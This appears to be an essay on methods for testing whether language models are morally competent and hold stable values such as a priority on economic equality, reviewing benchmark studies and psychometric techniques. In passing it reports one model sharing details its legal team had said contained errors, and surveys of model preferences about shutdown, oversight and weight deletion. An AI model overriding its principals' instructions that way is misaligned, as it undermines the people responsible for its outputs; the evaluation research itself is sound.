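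Another problem is that many considerations bear on a moral question and affect one another. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model has to recognize which details change the judgement.

The last problem is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve this, and suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. They also argue that a model whose users hold different views should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments. This makes competence harder to measure, because a model that gives different users different verdicts may be respecting their views or may have no view of its own.

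The proposed tests include new questions designed to expose imitation. One example involves artificial insemination and unusually complicated family relationships, which a model relying on familiar associations might presumably mistake for incest. The tests would also repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, and change both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details.

These tests still only observe behaviour, so a good enough imitation would pass. But the imitation would have to work on cases nobody had written about, and with combinations of details the model had never seen. A model that did this reliably would be responding to morally relevant considerations in the sense that Haas and colleagues require, even if it remained unclear whether it understood those considerations as a person does.

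### Finding what matters in a story

People who write moral test questions usually make them easier by leaving out irrelevant details and using words like "steal" that show what is at stake. To find out how much this helps models, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each short story, a model had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh their importance, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help.

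The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier studies. The researchers also collected replies from members of the public and kept the best one for each story. Then 590 other people compared replies in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The researchers gave each respondent a strength β, such that:

P(respondent i beats respondent j) = logistic(βᵢ − βⱼ)

With the strength of the human replies set to 0, GPT-4o's replies had a strength of 0.33 on identifying relevant features, so people would prefer its reply to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the human replies on any of the five tasks.

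The second experiment used 12 new stories that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the human replies at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strength fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of beating the human reply fell from about 53% to 41%. The models did about as well as the human replies at giving reasons and forming conclusions.

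The models also had less of an advantage in asking for missing information. Four models did this better than the human respondents on the published stories, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did on the new ones. This skill matters for decisions about redistribution, where an official may need to ask why a benefits claim was late before deciding whether to accept it.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models by picking out the relevant features for them. Their results support this, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The new stories could not have been in the training data, so the models may have had neither memory nor clear writing to help them. The people who wrote the human replies and judged the pairs also differed between experiments. Philosophers who took part in the second experiment did no better than the public on any task. Either moral philosophers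 are no better at such everyday dilemmas, or ordinary readers can't recognize expertise by comparing two replies.

Human judges are also slow, and a model used as a judge may not be morally sensitive itself. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids both problems by comparing a model's answers with one another. Researchers change a morally irrelevant detail in a story, and a program checks whether the model still names the same moral features. The method needs no judge or answer key, but a model that named the same wrong features every time would pass.

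### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) grades the content of a model's reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A typical criterion might be that the reasoning addresses how a decision would affect a particular person. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for a critical point. Another model checks which criteria the reasoning meets. A score of 100 means that the reasoning meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.

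Researchers can grade moral reasoning without deciding which conclusion is right. In a check on 30 cases, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion and another group wrote it for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference. Under similar criteria for redistribution, a model that answers 2 and one that answers 6 could both score highly if they both consider need, incentives and people's claims to what they earn.

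The best models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores underestimate the models. Lazar also coauthored the critical studies by Kilov and Snoswell. Zhu and Lazar point out that the experts had to list everything a good analysis should consider, while the models had to write an analysis. No sensible analysis mentions every relevant point, so they asked models to write lists of criteria too.

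On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by three frontier models included 83.6% to 89.0% of the considerations the experts had listed. The same models' open answers included 68.2% to 71.9%. In a set of 100 cases that favoured the experts, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that only the 11 models raised and 2,542 that only the experts raised. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s own rule about generality. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

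These results are a good reason not to treat a low *MoReBench* score as proof that a model doesn't know what matters, but they don't show that the model uses what it knows. A student can list ten considerations that bear on a wealth tax and then take a position out of party loyalty. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations shows knowledge and that organizing an answer is a further ability.

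The smaller models' scores show the limits of the result more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, captured 81.2% of the experts' points, only about eight percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. Yet its open answers scored just 54.4%. Either even very small models can identify most of what philosophers consider relevant, or the judging model gives credit too easily when the list is long. A researcher could test this by giving the judge a list that a model had written for a different dilemma and counting how many points it still accepted.

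### Stable verdicts and consistent rankings

Two studies from 2026 test for something more basic than good reasoning, which is whether a model's moral verdicts are orderly enough to reflect any set of considerations. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, nine models worked as agents in three simulated jobs. One had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without the required approval, another whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and a third whether to answer a customer's question about data directly or only send a link. Both options were defensible, so the researchers scored four properties of the pattern of choices:

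- Stability (S): rewording the scenario does not change the verdict.
- Monotonicity (M): as the stakes rise, the verdict may stay the same or switch, but it does not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness (D): the model does not choose each option about half the time.
- Pareto viability (P): when new information makes everyone involved favour one option, and the rules allow it, the model takes it.

They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so that a zero on any property makes the total zero:

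C = (S · M · D · P)^(1/4)

Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, with 100 runs for every combination. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data question. Rewording one scenario changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by as much as 99 percentage points.

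That figure is the largest gap at any single level of stakes, so it may exaggerate how erratic the model is. Sonnet recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Small shifts in Sonnet's price limit from one wording to another could produce a large gap at prices near the limit while barely changing its answers at very low and very high prices. Such shifts would still be a fault, but a smaller one than choosing at random.

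A high score does not show that a model acted for moral reasons, either. A model that never acted would score 0, because it would fail half of the cases that test Pareto viability. But Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 on the leak, where the researchers say that several smaller models did what an engineer asked, however serious the danger. On the data question, Sonnet scored 0.81 even though it sometimes insisted on sharing details that the legal team had said contained errors. Its Pareto score was 0.43, which means it chose correctly in about 72% of the cases that had a right choice, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers therefore describe these properties as a minimum requirement, not a complete test.

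Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested another minimum requirement, that a model's judgements about which wrongs are worse contain no cycles and therefore fit a ranking. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about violating a different moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

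In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the choices that the model made more than half the time. The model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also checked whether a mixture of several rankings could have produced the choices, as might happen if a model represented different moral views, and found that it could for 13 sets.

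These numbers can be consistent with the earlier finding that the largest models' preferences among three options formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Seven principles form 35 groups of three, and a set fails if even one group is a cycle. If each group independently had a 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail. A result of 36 out of 60 is also far better than chance. If a model picked a random favourite in every pair, only about 1 set in 400 would fit a ranking.

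The order of the stories is a more serious problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or changed how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. A model that always picked the first story could even produce a perfect ranking if the pairs always followed the same sequence. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, likewise found that changing only the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements.

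Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model compares wrongs A, B and C in two sets, and the table gives its probability of judging the first wrong in each pair to be worse:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
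|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Set 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both sets contain a cycle, but the averages fit the ranking A, B, C. A researcher who reported only the averages would describe a moral ranking that the model never used.

The researchers measured the probabilities that the models assigned to the first token of the answer, with reasoning switched off, so models that reason first might do better. Wasson and colleagues point out that even a perfect ranking would not establish competence, because a model could produce one without considering anything moral.

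### Two models that both answer 6

Suppose two models both give the income item a 6, and a researcher wants to know whether either has good reasons. She gives them a case about two market traders. Road works happened to send customers past Ana's stall, so she earned $8,000 this month while Ben earned $2,000 and cannot pay his rent. Both models say that Ana should give Ben $2,000. The researcher then changes one detail at a time, and runs each version often enough to separate real changes from random ones. With invented figures, the average answers might be:

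| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Need: Ben has $200,000 in savings | $500 | $2,000 |
| Desert: Ana earned more by working much longer hours | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Consent: both had freely agreed to keep whatever they earned | $800 | $2,000 |
| Irrelevant detail: the text introduces Ben before Ana | $2,000 | $3,200 |

Model A's pattern is evidence of competence because its answer changes with need, desert and consent but not with the order of the names. Model B's answer changes only with an irrelevant detail. Neither the original case nor the 6 could have revealed this difference.

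A model can be competent without answering like Model A. A model that based its answers only on need might change its answer when Ben has savings and leave it at $2,000 in every other version. Many people would disagree with the view that only need matters, but it is coherent, and some philosophers hold something like it. The researcher should worry more if a model gave Ben extra money because he had savings, or if it gave need as the only relevant factor and then cut his share because Ana had worked longer hours.

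Model A could also have learned a few simple rules, such as "savings reduce the transfer", but not the reasons for them. Putting the facts in a longer story with irrelevant details would make the rules harder to apply, and leaving out Ben's finances would show whether the model requests that information. Combining details is a stronger test. Suppose Ben agreed to keep only his own earnings because the market's owner threatened to take away his stall. An agreement made under threat carries little moral weight, so Model A's answer should rise from $800 back towards $2,000. If it stays at $800, the model has probably learned that agreements reduce transfers but not that they must be made freely.

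## A study that could support the claim

Changing one detail at a time, as with the two market traders, tests a model's reasons in a single case. To find out whether a model stably favours economic equality, a researcher also has to vary the questions, the contexts and the kind of response. None of the studies described so far did all of this for economic equality, but a single study could do it with existing methods.

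### What exactly the claim covers

"This chatbot values equality" is too vague to test. The researcher should first write down a claim that a result could contradict, such as: "Answering as its default assistant, this version prefers more equal incomes to a slightly larger total, in English-language advice, drafting and budgeting tasks that leave the choice to it." The plan then has to specify four things:

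- The version, with its full identifier and the dates of testing. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded when they queried each hosted model because providers can update these models without telling anyone.
- The system instructions and settings, including temperature, written reasoning and any tools.
- The persona, which for this claim is the default assistant. Speeches that the model writes for a client do not count.
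- The range of contexts. The researcher could list 200 realistic ones and draw 20 at random, so that the results say something about the other 180.

The bare survey question should be only one of these contexts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between countries, and between outcomes, either with no stated task or while working on a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The task changed the choices far more than rewording or temperature did. The bare question was not a neutral baseline, because on the country questions all five models leaned more towards richer countries with no task than they did on average.

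The models' broad ranking of outcomes mostly stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. The researcher should therefore predict separately whether the model prefers equality and how much it would give up for it.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on all questions of the same kind, which is more uncertain. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide to defining, running and reporting benchmark tests. Both documents concern benchmarks rather than values, but the distinction also applies to surveys of values. A researcher who averages a model's answers to 20 income questions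 needs to give a reason for generalizing beyond those questions.

### Rival explanations and predictions

Several other explanations could produce egalitarian answers, and each makes a prediction that the researcher can test:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model tends to agree | Statements worded in both directions | It also agrees that income gaps should be larger |
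| It picks whatever sounds kind | Options that people find equally respectable | It no longer prefers equality |
| It memorized answers to known surveys | Newly written cases | It favours equality only on the known surveys |
| It follows the user's politics | The same case from different users | Its choice changes with the user |
| It cares about the poor, not about equality | Narrowing the gap between middle and high incomes, with the poor unaffected | It does not mind the gap |

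Before collecting any data, the researcher should publish the predictions and the results that would refute them. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, did this for four predictions, though in the study's own repository rather than with a third party. One prediction was that five measures of preference would all correlate positively with one another. Two of the ten correlations were negative, so Hung reported that the prediction had failed. Without the advance record, it would have been easy to explain away the negative correlations.

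### Where the variation comes from

Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to split the variance in scores by source. Suppose a researcher tests many models on equality items in many contexts and finds these (invented) variances:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 0.25 |
| Model by context: differences that depend on the context | 0.30 |
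| Model by item: differences that depend on the item | 0.20 |
| Sampling noise | 0.25 |

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from lasting differences between models. If every model answers every item in every context, it is:

G = 0.25 / [0.25 + 0.30/c + 0.20/i + 0.25/(c·i·r)]

Here c is the number of contexts, i the number of items and r the number of repeats. The formula extends the idea behind Spearman–Brown to several sources of error. With four items in one context, repeated 100 times, the result is:

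G = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.0006) ≈ 0.42

With 20 items in 20 contexts, repeated five times, it is:

G = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.015 + 0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

The larger study does better because it covers more items and contexts, not because it collects 2,000 answers per model instead of 400. Asking 20 items once in each of 20 contexts also takes 400 answers and still gives a coefficient of 0.91. A million repeats of the four items in one context would leave the coefficient at 0.42, and an unlimited number of items in that context would raise it only to 0.45. Repetition removes sampling noise but gives no information about how the model answers in untested contexts.

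Some repetition is still necessary, because a study that runs everything once cannot separate sampling noise from real effects of particular combinations, such as one item in one context. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point and uses three runs.

Hung found the same pattern in real data after asking eight models for their preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, in five question formats with five repeats. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% changed with the format. The coefficient was 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

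The main analysis covers only five models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. The 87.6% figure also leaves out any preference that all five models share, although a model can value equality even if every other model does too. But the shared ranking was not very stable. It accounted for 17.9% of the total variance, while changes in that ranking from one format to another accounted for 29.7%. Reliability also varied by subject, with a coefficient of 0.89 for preferences about human oversight and zero for those about weight deletion.

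A study of equality therefore has to estimate its own variances, which takes a fair number of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a coefficient of 0.25 for safety scores from five models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the test could be useless or good. The share of variance due to sampling noise also depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), it was about 11% for the originality of models' ideas but 34% for their quantity.

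A coefficient of 0.91 would show that the study measures each model's average well, but not that a model's priority is stable. Suppose a model's average is 0.5 points on the egalitarian side of neutral, and its score varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.55 (a variance of 0.30). If its scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model will lean against equality in about 18% of contexts. Sampling more contexts makes this figure more precise but does not reduce it. The researcher therefore has to report both the average and how often the preference reverses.

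Some differences should not be averaged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting separately how results change with fixed choices such as temperature and scoring method. It also requires all versions of a prompt to measure the same construct, so versions that add relevant facts belong in a separate test.

### Three traits measured in three ways

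Generalizability theory can show that scores are consistent, but not that they measure equality. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Different measures of one trait should agree, and they should agree more with each other than with measures of other traits.

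One of their examples shows why a single method can mislead. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, which suggests a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to bosses in the interviews correlated at −0.10 with the same people's attitudes to bosses on a checklist. The interview method may therefore have produced the correlation between fathers and bosses.

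To test for a priority on equality, the researcher could also measure care for the poor, which people easily mistake for it, and agreeableness, which could make a model endorse anything that sounds kind:

| | Survey items | Allocation choices | Ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Agrees that income gaps should be smaller | Gives up part of the total to narrow gaps above the poorest | Raises the size of pay gaps when advising on salaries |
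| Care for the poor | Agrees that society should look after the poor | Raises the lowest income even if other gaps widen | Mentions people who cannot afford a proposed fee |
| Agreeableness | Says that it tends to go along with others | Accepts a division that a partner proposes | Gives way when a user objects without a reason |

The researcher would then correlate the scores across models. With invented figures, the most important correlations might be:

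| Measures compared | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality: items and allocations | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Equality: items and replies | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Equality: allocations and replies | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Equality items and care-for-the-poor allocations | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Equality items and care-for-the-poor items | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Equality items and agreeableness items | 0.15 | 0.75 |

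In the supporting results, different measures of equality agree best with each other. They also agree somewhat with measures of care for the poor, as expected, because raising the lowest incomes often narrows income gaps. In the other column, only the survey items agree with one another, so they probably measure a way of answering surveys, such as endorsing whatever sounds kind.

Other patterns would defeat only part of the claim. If, under every method, equality and care for the poor correlated as strongly with each other as each did with itself, the evidence would support a general concern for disadvantaged people, not a separate priority on equality. If the allocations and replies agreed with each other but not with the survey items, a model might still value equality, but its survey answers wouldn't be evidence of it. Campbell and Fiske add that when two methods disagree, one or both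 may be bad measures, or the trait may not be a single thing.

Estimating the correlations also requires many models. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73, and models from one developer are not fully independent. The correlations are evidence about the tests, not about the named model, so the claim also requires that model to favour equality on all three methods.

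*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) makes part of this comparison for models' descriptions of their own habits, such as refusing requests too readily. The models answered 300 items 30 times each, and their scores were highly reliable. But on average the scores correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of the same models' replies to ordinary prompts. People's ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of judging models, so the replies did differ in ways that observers could see.

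Contreras's results also give reason for caution about using a language model to score replies. Models' self-descriptions of responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user) correlated at 0.53 with the judging models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, but it suggests that models may share a bias about what makes a good assistant. People should therefore rate at least a sample of the replies about equality.

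### Conduct, context, updates and the model's internals

To test conduct, the researcher could reuse the city budget and have the model enter it in a working copy of a payment system. If the model gives up no more of the total to narrow income gaps than models with much lower equality scores do, its answers do not predict this kind of conduct.

The changed-context test would extend the relief-fund example by having the model choose after a long coding job and for users with different politics. As in that example, only relevant facts and duties should change how the model divides the fund.

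The number of contexts limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the model favours equality in 18 of 20 randomly drawn contexts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of contexts in the whole range where it does so is about 68% to 99%. To raise the lower limit to 90%, the researcher would need 36 contexts with no reversals.

After each model update, the researcher should repeat the study with the original cases and some new ones, since the published cases may have entered the training data. A different result would limit the claim to the old version without showing that the original result was wrong.

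If the weights are available, the researcher can also run the intervention outlined earlier, weakening a direction in the activations that predicts how the model divides money. If the claim is right, the model's allocations, survey answers and ordinary replies should all become less egalitarian, while its agreeableness should hardly change. If only the survey answers change, the direction probably controls how the model answers surveys. For closed models, only the developer or someone with similar access could run this test.

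None of these tests establishes moral competence, which needs a separate test of reasons, like the one with the market traders. The cases should go beyond money to matters such as honesty and consent, and should include some where equal shares are a mistake. A model could pass this test without giving equality special priority.

### Which evidence supports which conclusion

A researcher who can't do the whole study can still draw a weaker conclusion:

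| Conclusion | Minimum evidence | Defeating result |
|---|---|---|
| "Gave this answer here" | The full prompt and reply, with the version, date and settings | The record shows a different answer or a scoring error |
| "Tends to answer so" | Repeats in new sessions, with several wordings, both directions of agreement and both option orders | The answer depends on the wording, the direction or the order |
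| "Holds a stable priority in this range" | Choices that give up something else for equality, across many cases and randomly drawn contexts; agreement between items, allocations and replies; a conduct test | The preference often reverses when no relevant fact or duty has changed, another trait explains it, or conduct does not match it |
| "Is morally competent" | Judgements on new cases, across many moral topics, that change with relevant details and not with irrelevant ones | Irrelevant details change the judgements, or relevant ones repeatedly fail to |

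The researcher has to set a numerical threshold for "often" before seeing the data. A limit of one context in ten would be reasonable for a claim about a stable priority, though any exact figure is partly arbitrary. Intervening on the model's internals would greatly strengthen the claim that a priority causes the answers, but the minimum study doesn't require it.

A model might agree with the income item under every wording but divide money no differently from other models. It would then fail the test for the stronger conclusion, but the results would still support the weaker one, that the model tends to agree with the item.

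### Cost and the comparison with people

The full study would be large but not unusually expensive. Three traits, three methods, 20 cases, 20 contexts and two repeats come to 7,200 replies per model, or 216,000 for 30 models. By comparison, Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices. Hung made 11,528 calls in 102 minutes, and at that rate the replies would take about 32 hours. At an assumed average of one cent each, they would cost $2,160, though long contexts and written reasoning could multiply that.

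Human ratings need not cost much more. Contreras paid 151 people $2.50 per session for 906 ratings, or about 42 cents per rating if each person did one session. At that price, three ratings for each of 40 replies from 30 models would cost about $1,500. It would be harder to write cases that separate equality from care for the poor, and to check that people agree the cases do so.

In everyday life we don't demand this much evidence before saying that a person values equality, but we usually know more about her than one survey answer. We may have seen how she votes, spends money and treats people, and we can assume that she has a continuing life in which her commitments matter to her. Even so, we often misjudge people, and a single answer from a stranger would be weak evidence too.

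Psychologists who make claims about people's traits have faced a similar standard since at least 1959, when Campbell and Fiske found that existing tests rarely met their criteria. Psychologists kept using many tests that fell short, which partly supports the objection. But this is a reason to be more careful with claims about people, and it doesn't justify relaxing the standard for models.

The objection is right that the test shouldn't require an internal intervention. Nobody has to alter a person's brain to show that she values equality, so a model shouldn't fail just because its weights aren't public. Testing the model in such varied contexts is easier to defend, because one version may draft budgets, advise voters and assess benefits claims on the same day, under different instructions and with no memory of the other tasks.
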